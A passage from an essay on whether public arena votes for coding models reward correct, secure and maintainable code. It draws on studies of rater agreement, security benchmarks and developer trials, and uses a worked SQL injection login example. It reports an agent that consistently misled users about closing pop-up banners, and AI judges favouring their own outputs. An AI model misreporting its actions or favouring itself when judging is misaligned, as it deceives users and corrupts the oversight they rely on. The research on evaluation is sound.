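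The annotators' choices separated the models less clearly than the judge's scores did. WebCoder met 72.8% of the requirements and GPT-5.4 met 59.6%. Annotators comparing screenshots preferred WebCoder in 35% of pairs and GPT-5.4 in 27.5%, and called the rest ties. If each tie counts as half a win, WebCoder scored 54%. With only 40 pairs, the margin of error is about 12 points, so this result is compatible with no preference. WebCoder's score was clearly different from an even split only against Gemini 3 Flash, where it was 66%.

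Unlike these annotators, arena voters can click on the filter or try to add a seventh shop, so the comments support letting people run the programs. But the judge checked the order for 499 postcards because of the checklist, which arena voters don't have.

### Why the less reliable model can win

Even voters who notice every failure, visible or hidden, may rank the less reliable model first. The earlier bill-splitting calculation covered a single pair in which exactly one program was correct. But an arena's ranking averages over many requests, and on a large share of them both programs work or both fail.

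Suppose model A produces a correct program for 80% of requests and model B for 60%, and whether one succeeds has no bearing on whether the other does. B's programs look better. There are four possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Share of requests | What decides the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Both programs work | 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% | Polish |
| Only A's works | 0.8 × 0.4 = 32% | Correctness, if the voter notices |
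| Only B's works | 0.2 × 0.6 = 12% | Correctness, if the voter notices |
| Both fail | 0.2 × 0.4 = 8% | Polish |

The programs differ in correctness on 44% of requests. When they do, a voter notices with probability d and chooses the one that works. In all other cases, the voter goes by polish, and B wins 70% of the time. A's win rate is therefore

0.32d + 0.30 × (1 − 0.44d) = 0.30 + 0.188d

If voters never notice a difference in correctness, A wins 30% of the votes and trails B by 147 rating points. If they notice half the differences, A wins 39.4%. If they notice all of them, A wins 48.8% and still trails by about 8 points, although it fails half as often as B.

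A loses in this last case because voters choose on polish when both programs work or both fail, which happens on 56% of requests. A gets the 32% of votes where only its program works, and B gets the 12% where only B's works. The remaining 56% splits 70 to 30 in B's favour, which adds 39 percentage points to B's total and 17 to A's, so B wins by 51% to 49%.

The 70% is an invented figure, and the result depends on it. The next table gives the share of polish-based votes that B needs in order to draw level with A:

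| Differences in correctness that voters notice | B's share of polish-based votes needed for a tie |
|---|---|
| 10% | 51% |
| 25% | 53% |
| 50% | 56% |
| 100% | 68% |

If voters miss most faults, even a slight advantage in looks puts B, the worse model, ahead. If they catch every fault, B needs to win more than two thirds of the votes decided by looks. The developers in Liu and colleagues' study identified the working function in about three quarters of pairs. If arena voters caught 75% of faults, B would need about 61% of the votes decided by looks.

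The "both bad" button helps A a little. Suppose voters notice every failure and press this button whenever neither program works. An arena that counts each such vote as half a win for each model would give A 50.4% of the total, just enough to lead. But voters have to recognise that both programs are broken, which is harder than spotting that one works and the other doesn't.

The example also assumes that the two models succeed or fail independently, which probably overstates A's share of the votes. In practice, two models are likely to succeed on the same easy requests and fail on the same hard ones. In the extreme case, A solves everything that B solves plus another 20% of requests. The programs then differ in correctness on 20% of requests instead of 44%, and A wins 44% of the votes even if voters notice every difference.

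Polish also matters more as models improve. Suppose A is correct on 98% of requests and B on 95%, again independently. Exactly one of them is then correct on about 7% of requests. If B still wins 70% of the votes that depend on polish, A gets only 33% of all votes, even if voters always pick the working program when only one works. The voters may not be mistaken, since both programs usually work. But B fails two and a half times as often as A, and someone who needs a payment system could not learn this from the ranking.

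The same arithmetic may help explain why correctness stood out so clearly in Wang and colleagues' results. Voters marked 52% of Claude Sonnet 4's attempts as correct and 12% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. If the two agents succeeded independently, exactly one would have completed the task in just over half of their comparisons, giving voters many chances to reward it. With two strong agents that succeed 98% and 95% of the time, voters would have that chance in about one of every 15 comparisons.

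## Do votes favour secure and maintainable code?

When two strong agents both deliver a working program, voters have to choose on something other than correctness. Security and maintainability matter a great deal to anyone who will keep the software, but problems with either are unlikely to surface in the few minutes before a vote. A security flaw does no harm until someone attacks the program, and poor structure causes no trouble until someone has to change the code.

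### Two login forms

Suppose the bill-splitting application now has user accounts, and two agents have each written a login form. The forms look identical. Each takes a name and a password and asks a database whether they match a user. Most databases accept such requests in a language called SQL. For a user named anna, both programs in effect send this one (a real site should also scramble the passwords it stores):

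`SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = 'anna' AND password = 'tulip7'`

The right password works with either form, and a wrong password fails with either. The difference lies in how the programs put the request together. The first program pastes whatever the user typed into the text of the request:

`"... WHERE name = '" + name + "' AND password = '" + password + "'"`

The second program sends the request with placeholders and hands over the typed values separately:

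`"... WHERE name = ? AND password = ?"`

An attacker can now type `anna' --` as the name, with any password at all. The first program sends:

`SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = 'anna' --' AND password = 'x'`

The attacker's quotation mark ends the name, and the two hyphens turn the rest of the line, including the password check, into a comment. The database ignores comments, so the attacker gets into Anna's account without the correct password. Programmers call this attack SQL injection. The second program looks for a user whose name is literally `anna' --`, finds none and rejects the login.

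A voter could find the flaw by accident. If someone named O'Brien tried the first form, the apostrophe would end the name too early and the login would fail with an error. The voter would probably take this for a minor bug. Voters who didn't see this error would choose on other grounds, such as the shape of the button.

### Whether people notice security flaws

Voters who open the source code can see the difference, because it is in a single line. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, tested how many developers would spot almost exactly this flaw. They asked 146 people, most of them experienced developers, to review a change to a program that manages employees' holidays, without mentioning security. In the version that 80 of them reviewed, the program pasted an employee number straight into an SQL query. Fifty-two of the 80 (65%)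 reported the flaw. The researchers then told the other 28 that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and 13 of them found it while 15 still did not.

The remaining 66 people reviewed code with a less well-known flaw. The program accepted negative amounts, which a dishonest employee could exploit. Only 14 found it at first, and seven more found it after the warning.

Many of those who found the SQL flaw only after the warning said they hadn't been thinking about security. One had been "looking mainly for good programming practices". Arena voters get no such warning, and many will never open the source code, so 65% is probably too optimistic for them, even for a flaw this well known. They can compare two programs, but that did not help much in Liu and colleagues' study, where developers asked specifically about security saw no difference in almost three quarters of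 the pairs.

Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, came closer to a vote. They asked 79 master's students and 14 professionals to choose between two repairs, one written by GPT-4o and one by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for each of four real vulnerabilities in Java programs. Every repair had passed tests that reproduce the problem, and the researchers had checked each one by hand. The experiment therefore shows how people choose between two repairs that work, but not whether they would reject one that doesn't.

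Participants still gave security as a reason in 45% of their written explanations. One rejected a repair, saying its filter "can probably be bypassed". These participants may have spotted weaknesses that the tests and the researchers missed, or seen differences that weren't there. They also knew from the start that the code had a vulnerability and what kind it was.

After each choice, the researchers falsely told participants that a person had written one of the two repairs, and some switched to that one. Anonymous voting protects arenas from this particular bias.

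People who write code with an AI assistant can also misjudge how secure the code is. *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry et al., 2022) found that participants with an assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, but were more likely to believe it was secure. Among participants with the assistant, those whose answers were insecure trusted it more to write secure code than those whose answers were secure. The assistant used a 2022 model, so the rate of flaws is out of date, but the finding about misplaced confidence is more likely to last because it concerns people.

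*Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (2023) describes a lab study in which developers often accepted insecure suggestions from AI tools that the researchers had deliberately corrupted. People also vote in *Copilot Arena* by accepting a suggestion, so some of those votes may well have gone to insecure code.

None of this is a direct test of arena votes, and no published study appears to have run one. Researchers would need to take pairs of programs that arena visitors have already voted on, check each program for vulnerabilities, and count how often the safer one won.

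### Working code is often insecure

Agents often write insecure code, at least on tasks where security is easy to get wrong, so it matters that voters miss security flaws. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, built a benchmark called SusVibes from 186 features of open-source Python projects. A programmer had once written each feature with a vulnerability that the project later fixed. The researchers removed the feature, asked an agent to write it again from a description that didn't mention the risk, and ran separate tests for function and security. Claude Sonnet 4, running in the agent framework SWE-agent, wrote working code for 57% of the tasks, but code that was both working and secure for only 11.8%.

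One of its working but insecure solutions checks passwords in Django, a widely used system for building websites. The secure version does a dummy calculation when there is no usable password to check, so that every login attempt takes about the same time. The agent's version replied immediately in those cases, so an attacker could work out which usernames exist by timing the replies. A voter would have to measure tiny delays to notice the flaw.

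Agents have since become much better at writing code that works, but security has improved less. Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* extends SusVibes to 200 tasks and covers 21 combinations of agent and model, tested between February and May 2026. Endor Labs sells security tools for code agents, so it has an interest in the problem looking serious. These are four of its results:

| Agent and model | Code worked | Code worked and was secure |
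|---|---|---|
| Cursor with GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 24.0% |
| Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.9% | 11.2% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 10.6% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 62.6% | 22.4% |

In the Cursor agent, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote working code equally often, but GPT-5.5 wrote code that was also secure more than twice as often. Voters who judged only whether the code worked, and always judged correctly, would rank the two as equals. More generally, the share of working code was almost no guide to security among strong agents. Across the 14 of 21 combinations that produced working code for at least 60% of the tasks, the percentage of tasks with working code and the percentage with code that was also secure had a correlation of about −0.1. Across all 21, the correlation was about 0.7, mainly because the weakest combinations did badly on both measures.

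The newest benchmark of this kind had similar results. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, October 2026) reports results for six frontier models on 450 tasks in seven programming languages. The instructions never mentioned security, and hidden security tests attacked the running program. The models wrote working code for 74–91% of the tasks, but even the best, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that was both working and secure for only 25.1%.

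One task asked for a service that imports data from uploaded YAML files. Kimi K3's version passed all 14 functional tests but failed all four security tests, because it followed instructions hidden in an uploaded file about which program objects to create. The versions by Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol read the files safely and passed every test. As with the login forms, a person who uploaded an ordinary file would see no difference between the three versions.

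The models were best at protections that are part of writing code carefully, such as checking that a program stays within its own memory, and succeeded in 34% of attempts at these tasks. They succeeded in only 0.7% of attempts when the protection depended on an unstated policy about which information to withhold. A voter is unlikely to notice that such a protection is missing, because nobody asked for it.

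Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, found that security improved with capability across thirteen current models. Frontier agents still wrote working but insecure code for about four in ten SusVibes tasks. On *SecureVibeBench* (2026), the best agent wrote correct and secure code for 23.8% of the 105 C and C++ tasks.

These rates don't apply to arena requests in general. The benchmarks use features that programmers have got wrong before, and Wu and colleagues deliberately favoured difficult cases. A chess game that runs in the browser and stores nothing, for example, gives an attacker little to exploit. The rates are more relevant to Arena's newer ranking for full-stack applications, which often have user accounts and a database.

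### How little security could affect a ranking

The benchmark by Wu and colleagues also allows a rough estimate of how often security could decide a vote. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both wrote working, secure code for 62 of the 450 tasks. Only Fable did so for another 51, and only GPT for 49. So exactly one of the two programs was working and secure on about 22% of the tasks.

Suppose the other program always worked but was insecure, and voters picked the secure one 23% of the time, as the developers in Liu and colleagues' study did. Security would then decide about 5% of the votes (0.22 × 0.23). Those votes would split almost evenly between the two models, so their ratings would hardly change. Both assumptions probably make the estimate too high, because some of the other programs failed for reasons other than security and arena voters look less carefully than those developers did.

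Developers who want to rise in an arena therefore have little reason to improve security. Wu and colleagues repeated their test on four of the models with one added sentence asking for code "free of any plausible vulnerabilities". The share of GPT-5.6 Sol's code that was both working and secure rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, while the share that worked fell by only 1.5 points. Two other models gained 16–17 points in working and secure code, and the fourth gained one. Arena votes would hardly reflect such an improvement, because the programs would look and behave much as before.

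*Vibe Coding and Web Application Security* (2026) compared two versions of six web applications, one built from an ordinary request and the other from a request that also asked for security. The ordinary versions had 51 confirmed flaws and the others had 24. All 13 of the most serious flaws were in the ordinary versions, which had problems such as missing login checks and passwords stored as plain text. Pairs like these could be used to test whether voters favour secure code, because the researchers already know which version is safer.

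People also tend to leave security out of code unless someone asks for it. *Less is More* (2022) describes an earlier experiment in which 40 computer science students wrote code to store passwords. None of the students who weren't asked for security stored the passwords securely, while twelve of those who were asked took at least some precautions. People who don't think of security when writing a program probably won't think of it when voting on one.

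### What maintainers reject

Researchers can test a program's security by attacking it, but they have no equally direct test for maintainability. They can instead ask maintainers, who look after a project and decide which changes to accept. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, did this in *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). A pull request (PR) is a proposed change to a project, and merging it means accepting it.

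METR had four maintainers from three Python projects review 296 AI-written patches for 95 reported problems. The patches came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and all but 31 had passed SWE-bench's automatic tests. The maintainers said whether they would merge each patch or ask for changes, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

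To see how strict the maintainers were, METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted scored 50%. Even after this adjustment, METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI patches that had passed the tests. On average, the models' adjusted scores were 24 percentage points lower than their scores on the automatic tests.

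The maintainers could give one of three main reasons for rejecting a patch: it did not solve the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was poor, for example because it was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. They gave all three, so the tests had missed some plain errors as well as poor quality. The models differed in code quality in ways that pass rates did not show. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, and GPT-5 wrote considerably lower-quality code than Anthropic's models.

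This is good evidence that expert judgement adds something to tests, but much weaker evidence about arena votes. The maintainers reviewed one patch at a time for a project they knew well. Most of the patches were probably short, since the human ones changed about 17 lines on average. METR also paid the maintainers and offered a bonus for good reviews. Arena voters usually judge a new program that has no project conventions to break, and they will never have to maintain it.

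The 68% figure is also a reason to be cautious about expert judgement, because it means maintainers rejected about a third of the patches that their own projects had accepted. They may have rejected some because they lacked their usual automatic checks, or because standards had changed since. Asking them to choose between two patches might have helped, because a strict reviewer would be equally strict with both. The comparison with human patches is also slightly unfair, because the agents had one attempt, whereas people usually revise their patches after feedback. METR does not claim that the agents were incapable of doing the same.

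### What happens when another developer takes over

A more direct way to measure maintainability is to time how long someone else takes to change the code. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) did this in *Echoes of AI* with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. In the second phase, the researchers randomly assigned new participants to extend one of these solutions without AI help.

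The new developers took about as long whether or not the earlier developer had used AI, and the quality of their code did not differ significantly. Borg and colleagues measured quality partly with CodeHealth, a score from 1 to 10 that falls when a file contains warning signs such as needless complexity. CodeHealth is a product of CodeScene, where Borg works. In the first phase, the median completion time was 30.7% shorter with an AI assistant, so the earlier developers seem to have saved time without leaving extra work for the next person.

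The experiment took place in late 2024, before code agents were common. A developer was in charge of every solution and could correct the assistant's code before handing it on. When an agent writes a whole application from one request, the code may go unread. The participants also made only one round of changes, so the experiment could not detect problems that build up slowly.

Kadam describes SlopCodeBench, a benchmark that looks for such problems by having agents repeatedly extend their own programs. In most runs, the code became more verbose and its structure got worse. Asking for better quality gave the agents a cleaner start, but the code then deteriorated at the same rate. A voter who sees only the first version would miss this decline. Code Arena's follow-up requests might reveal some of it, if an agent's tangled code makes a later change fail.

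Maintainers in METR's study found quality problems in many AI patches, while developers in Borg and colleagues' study had no measurable trouble extending AI-assisted code. One likely reason for the difference is that METR studied patches that agents had written alone. Another is that reviewers may object to things that don't slow down the next developer, such as an unusual style. If so, even an expert's vote for tidier code does not necessarily favour code that is easier to maintain.

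### How long agents' code survives

Projects also record every later change, so researchers can see how long code lasts before someone modifies it. Studies have disagreed about whether agents' code lasts longer than human code, and *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) examined why.

They followed 854,139 lines that people and agents had added to 215 open-source projects, and compared the two with a hazard ratio:

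hazard ratio = rate at which agents' lines are modified / rate at which people's lines are modified

Both rates refer to lines of the same age that nobody has modified yet. An earlier study by Xia and Miller found a ratio of 1.11, which means that agents' lines were 11% more likely to be modified at any given moment, though the difference was not statistically significant.

Rahman and colleagues repeated their analysis in 88 ways, varying choices such as what counts as a modification and whether to compare code only within the same project. In almost all of them, code from agents that work under a developer's supervision, mostly GitHub Copilot, tended to last longer than human code, though the size of the difference varied.

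For Devin, an agent that works on its own, the result depended on the method. When the researchers treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 analyses comparing code across projects showed that Devin's code was modified sooner. But lines are not independent, since a single decision to clean up a project can change 5,000 of them. When the researchers allowed for this, only three of the 22 analyses still showed a difference, no more than when they shuffled the labels at random. Comparisons within the same project showed no difference.

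Even a clear result would be hard to interpret. Code can stay unchanged because it is good, because nobody uses it, or because developers are afraid to change it. Developers may also change good code often because the product is growing. It would help to know why they changed it, but the answer depends on how the changes are classified. Simple keyword rules suggested that people modified Devin's code for different reasons than human code, but more accurate classification by language models showed no such difference.

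All of this code had also passed some kind of review before it entered a project. The study can't show what would have happened to code that reviewers rejected, or to programs that won an arena vote and nobody used again.

### What people say they value and what they choose

Some research on training models assumes that people prefer secure and clean code. In *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences*, Yin, Ni and colleagues (2025) built six training tasks from the programming problems in APPS, covering correctness, security, warning signs of poor structure, efficiency, complexity and conciseness. Each task used pairs of solutions, with one labelled as preferred and the other as rejected. Most developers would probably say they want these qualities, but that doesn't establish that they would choose the same solutions in a blind vote.

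Using "human preferences" for both security test results and human votes obscures a difference in what models learn from them. A model trained on pairs in which a security test picks the "preferred" solution learns to pass that test, while one trained on votes might learn to write a login form with a nicer button.

People also differ in what they say they value. Kadam cites industry workshops in which practitioners put maintainability and readability first, while academic research on code quality paid more attention to security and speed. In the experiment by Iannone and colleagues, security was the most common reason for choosing a repair, mentioned in 45% of explanations, followed by ease of understanding (36%). Only 20% mentioned maintainability. The 14 professionals mentioned ease of understanding more often than security (43% and 27%), though with so few people, the difference from the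 students could be due to chance.

The same experiment offers a partial check on these stated reasons, because participants had rated both repairs before choosing. When one repair scored a point higher on a five-point scale, the odds of choosing it rose by these factors, with the other ratings held constant:

| Rating | Odds of choosing the repair |
|---|---|
| It preserves what the code already does | × 2.6 |
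| I understand how it removes the vulnerability | × 2.5 |
| It removes the vulnerability | × 2.1 |
| It needs no further changes | × 1.9 |

The differences between these factors are too small, for an experiment of this size, to rank them firmly. But even among people who were equally sure that a repair worked, understanding it mattered. That is encouraging for maintainability, since the next developer also has to understand the code. It is less encouraging for security, because a secure repair can be harder to understand than an insecure one. The ratings are also participants' opinions, so they show which beliefs went with a choice, not whether those beliefs were true.

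Nobody appears to have compared arena votes with an independent measure of maintainability. BigCodeArena's optional verdicts on maintainability record what voters think of the code, but not how hard it would be to change. Researchers could measure this by giving the winning and losing programs to new developers, as Borg and colleagues did with their participants' solutions, and timing the same change in each.

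## Does it matter who votes and how long they look?

If arena voters miss many flaws, one remedy is to find better judges. The maintainers in METR's review rejected many patches that had passed every test, which suggests that the right judges catch more flaws. But expertise can mean several different advantages, and arena voters already have one that most hired experts lack.

### Four kinds of expertise

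*Programming skill* lets people read code and predict what it will do. A skilled programmer reading the login form's code might spot the line that pastes the user's name into a database query. *Knowledge of the codebase* means knowing a particular project's conventions and fragile parts. Someone who maintains the bill-splitting application would know that the service charge appears in nine places. People who *wrote the request* know what they wanted, including anything they forgot to mention, such as that one friend never pays for wine. *Time spent checking* helps everybody. Even someone who can't program may try splitting 10 euros among three people if they have ten minutes.

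Public arenas are open to anyone, so little is known about their voters' programming skill. *Copilot Arena*'s voters were at least writing code when they voted. Scale Labs, which runs a rival arena called Showdown, used a language model to sort users into 12 professions by the latest job title on their résumés. Job titles don't measure skill, but they let researchers check whether software developers vote differently from accountants.

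Knowledge of the codebase rarely matters on Code Arena, because most voters are judging a program that didn't exist before they asked for it. They usually have the third advantage because they wrote the request themselves, unless they clicked a sample request, as many did on WebDev Arena.

Arena voters are weakest on time:

| Raters | Programming skill | Knew the code | Wrote the request | Typical time |
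|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Copilot Arena*'s users | Programmers | Yes | Yes | 6–9 seconds |
| BigCodeArena's voters | Open to anyone | No | Usually | 30 seconds or less in most applications |
| Liu and colleagues' developers | Mostly over two years' experience | No | No | 7.8 minutes |
| Wen and colleagues' raters | Mostly students | No | No | 9 minutes |

The people who wrote the requests spent the least time judging, and those who spent the most time were judging somebody else's request. Comparing these groups therefore can't show whether writing the request or spending more time is the bigger advantage.

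### How often raters agree

For *WebDevJudge*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had experts judge some of WebDev Arena's pairs again. They took 10,501 public votes and removed unclear requests and applications that didn't start. Two experts then tried both applications in 100 of the remaining pairs and chose a winner or a tie.

They agreed with each other on 65% of the pairs, but with the original voters on only 53%. To raise agreement, Li and colleagues introduced a rubric for each request, made up of yes-or-no tests of what the user intended, how the page looks and how it behaves. For the bill-splitting page, one test might be whether the shares change when the user edits the total. They wrote rubrics for 50 pairs by hand, then had a language model do the same.

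| Raters compared | Agreement with ties | Agreement without ties |
|---|---|---|
| Two experts, no rubric | 65.0% | 91.3% |
| Experts and original voters, no rubric | 53.0% | 77.4% |
| Experts with a human-written rubric | 92.0% | 95.5% |
| Experts with an AI-written rubric | 90.0% | 95.1% |

Most of the disagreement between the two experts was about ties. If the right-hand column leaves out every pair that either expert called a tie, the experts chose opposite winners in at most six or seven of the 100 pairs. In the other 29 or so disagreements, one expert called a tie and the other picked a winner. The rubric helped mainly with these cases, by clarifying what counts as a difference.

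More seriously, when the experts and the original voters both picked a winner, they picked different ones 23% of the time. Li and colleagues suspect that raw votes reflect subjective bias, and hurried voting would also explain the result. But the original voters wrote the requests, so they may sometimes have known better than the experts what they wanted.

Anupam, Brown and colleagues (*BrowserArena*, 2025) repeated a vote on agents that navigate websites rather than write code. They chose 25 tasks at random and collected 165 new judgements from paid participants. The participants saw the same log and animated recording of each agent as the original voter, and took 57 seconds on average to choose.

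The majority of the new voters agreed with the original voter on 63.2% of the tasks, and individual new voters agreed with each other 57.6% of the time. Without ties, these figures rose to 100% and 83%. Anupam and colleagues conclude that people disagree mostly about how large a difference must be to count as a win. This fits the result for the two experts in *WebDevJudge*, but the 100% is probably based on few tasks. The 63.2% matches 12 out of 19 tasks but no whole number out of 25, so the comparison probably covers about 19 tasks, and fewer without ties.

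### Why raters can agree and still be wrong

As with BigCodeArena's repeated votes, agreement doesn't rule out a shared mistake. Suppose two raters compare pairs in which exactly one program works. In a share s of the pairs, the faulty program looks better and its fault is so well hidden that both raters choose it. In the rest, each rater is right with probability p, and their mistakes are independent. Then

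agreement = s + (1 − s) × (p² + (1 − p)²)

accuracy = (1 − s) × p

With p at 95% and no hidden faults, the raters agree on 90.5% of the pairs and each is right 95% of the time. If 30% of the pairs contain a hidden fault, agreement rises to 93% while accuracy falls to 67%. A researcher who saw only the agreement would judge the second set of votes slightly better.

Wen and colleagues' time-limited raters showed a similar pattern, with verdicts that matched each other more closely than they matched the truth. A rubric can have the same effect because everyone who uses it makes the same checks. If it doesn't cover amounts that don't divide evenly, careful raters will agree with each other and miss the one-cent error.

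Agents can also mislead every rater in the same way. In *BrowserArena*, DeepSeek-R1 ranked first although it was the only one of the five models that couldn't process images. Anupam and colleagues found that it consistently misled users about whether it had closed pop-up banners. They don't show that this won it votes, but a new group of voters reading the same log could easily believe the same false statement.

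### Professionals who take an hour

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) gave raters far more time. It is OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, with tasks from 44 occupations. For its public set of 220 tasks, experts in the relevant occupation compared an AI system's work with a human professional's, without being told which was which. The experts had at least four years of experience, and each comparison took them over an hour on average.

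They still often disagreed. Patwardhan and colleagues counted the same verdict from two graders as full agreement, and a tie from one and a winner from the other as half. By this measure, agreement was 71%, whereas picking a winner by coin flip would give 50%. When other experts reviewed cases that GPT-5 had lost to the human professional, they thought GPT-5's work was better about 23% of the time. So qualified people can spend an hour checking work and still disagree about which is better, at least when style and relevance count alongside accuracy.

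Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reported that in software development, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were usually judged better than the human professionals. Across all occupations, Claude won or tied only 47.6% of the time. The software result is weak evidence because the public set has only five tasks per occupation. Each model produced three outputs per task and three people graded each output, so the 45 judgements per model all concern the same five tasks. The 71% agreement also covers all occupations, so it may not apply to software.

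Professionals also noticed polish. Claude did especially well on layout and formatting, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025), Claude won 14% of comparisons on plain text but 48% on PowerPoint presentations. This gap doesn't isolate the effect of appearance, because different occupations produce different kinds of file.

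In a small experiment, Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to convert its documents to images, inspect them for formatting errors and check its work before submitting. Its win rate rose by five percentage points. Many of the errors this removed were real defects, such as black squares in PDFs, so the expert graders were right to care about them. But the experiment shows that a developer can win more votes from experts, as from ordinary voters, by improving what is easy to see.

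The blinding was also imperfect. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok, so some graders may have guessed which system they were judging.

Models have since overtaken the human professionals. A 2026 poster on *GDPval* put the best model at roughly 74% wins and ties. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* later reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. The best models are harder to tell apart when they score this high against the same human reference. Patwardhan and colleagues anticipated this and suggested replacing the human's work with a strong model's, which would turn GDPval into a head-to-head comparison of AI systems, judged by professionals.

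### Expert requests without certified experts

Arena may not have recruited such judges for its Arena Expert ranking, despite the name. Arena's *Studying the Frontier*, published in December 2025, describes the ranking as including only "the hardest prompts from expert users", and Arena's help page defines it by prompts "created by expert contributors". Both describe which requests count, and neither mentions checking a voter's qualifications. *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Chiang and Dunlap, 2024) describes a similar, older category that selected complex and demanding requests from the site's users.

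The selection changes the ranking a great deal. These are the ratings of two models that were almost level on general requests:

| Model | General requests | Expert requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1460 | 1545 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1465 | 1440 |

Claude's predicted win rate against Grok was 49% on general requests and 65% on expert requests. Across 139 models, those that reason at length before answering typically gained 15 points on expert requests, while the others typically lost nine. Arena had already applied style control, so response length and formatting probably don't explain much of these differences.

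Arena attributes the larger gaps to experts' higher standards. That may be partly right, because someone who can write a difficult question about compilers probably knows something about them. But a student can paste in a difficult question without being able to judge the answer. Hard requests also produce larger gaps between models no matter who votes, since both models often get easy ones right. Arena could test these explanations by showing the same pairs of answers to vetted experts and ordinary visitors. The comparison was not specific to code, so it doesn't show how Code Arena's ranking would change.

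### Do developers know when AI has helped them?

Another way to test developers' judgement is to compare what they think of an AI tool with how much it helps them. Mozannar, Chen and colleagues did this in *The RealHumanEval* (2024), in which 243 programmers solved coding tasks, most with help from one of seven language models. The models either completed code as the programmer typed or answered questions in a chat window.

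Models with better benchmark scores generally made programmers more productive, though not in proportion to the scores. The researchers also recorded how often programmers accepted a model's suggestions or copied its code from the chat. These rates tracked how helpful programmers found the model, but did not reliably track how well the programmers did on the tasks. This is directly relevant to *Copilot Arena*, where accepting a suggestion counts as the vote. The evidence is weak, however, because the study compared only a few models, all now old, and programmers saw one suggestion at a time instead of choosing between two.

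METR's randomised trial in early 2025 studied 16 experienced open-source developers who had all four kinds of expertise. They chose 246 tasks from projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer on average with AI, but the developers believed that it had cut the time by 20%.

The slowdown itself is out of date. METR (2026) published results from a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the original trial:

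| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Original developers, second experiment | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Newly recruited developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30–50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand. Developers using several agents at once also found it hard to say how long a task had taken. METR considers the new data very weak evidence about the size of the speedup.

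Selection may have affected the original trial too. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that they withheld tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. This could explain the slowdown, but not why developers misjudged their speed on the tasks they did submit.

Later self-reports are hard to interpret for the same reason. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent estimated that AI had made them three times as fast. METR's staff gave lower estimates of the value AI added than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the gap in the earlier trial.

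Votes depend on whether people can tell which of two programs is better, and developers could overestimate both and still rank them correctly. The second experiment provides slight evidence that developers' impressions are useful for such comparisons. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated a 6% speedup overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Developers were partly right about where AI would help more, even though they were unreliable at judging how much it helped.

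METR's trial undermines the assumption that skill, familiarity with the code and hours of use are enough to correct a mistaken impression, though it doesn't show that experienced developers would choose the wrong program. A developer who worked on a task with AI never saw how long the same task would have taken without it.

### AI-written critiques as an aid to raters

An arena could point out possible faults to its existing voters instead of finding better voters. OpenAI tested this idea with CriticGPT, a model trained to criticise code, which McAleese and colleagues described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). To create training examples with known faults, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and the model learned to write comments identifying them.

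On code with naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The model caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the model found about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer false ones. That model is now obsolete, and current models probably find many more bugs, but raters still have to decide which warnings to believe.

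A critique could greatly improve a vote. In the earlier calculation, the correct page got 37% of the votes when 10% of voters noticed the missing cent. If a critique led half of the voters to notice, the correct page would get 65%. But the correct page could lose just as many votes if a critique falsely warned about it, and the result would then depend more on which page the critic accused than on the missing cent.

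More recent work suggests that the form of the help matters. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied people checking factual claims. An AI assistant made them more accurate, but showing its verdict, explanation and confidence led them to rely on it too much. They trusted the assistant more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. The task was not programming, so the result may not carry over.

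A critic can also be biased towards one of the competitors. Arena reported in September 2026 that LLM judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do. If a critic has the same preference, it may criticize programs by its own model less harshly, and voters who follow it would adopt that bias even without knowing which model wrote either program.

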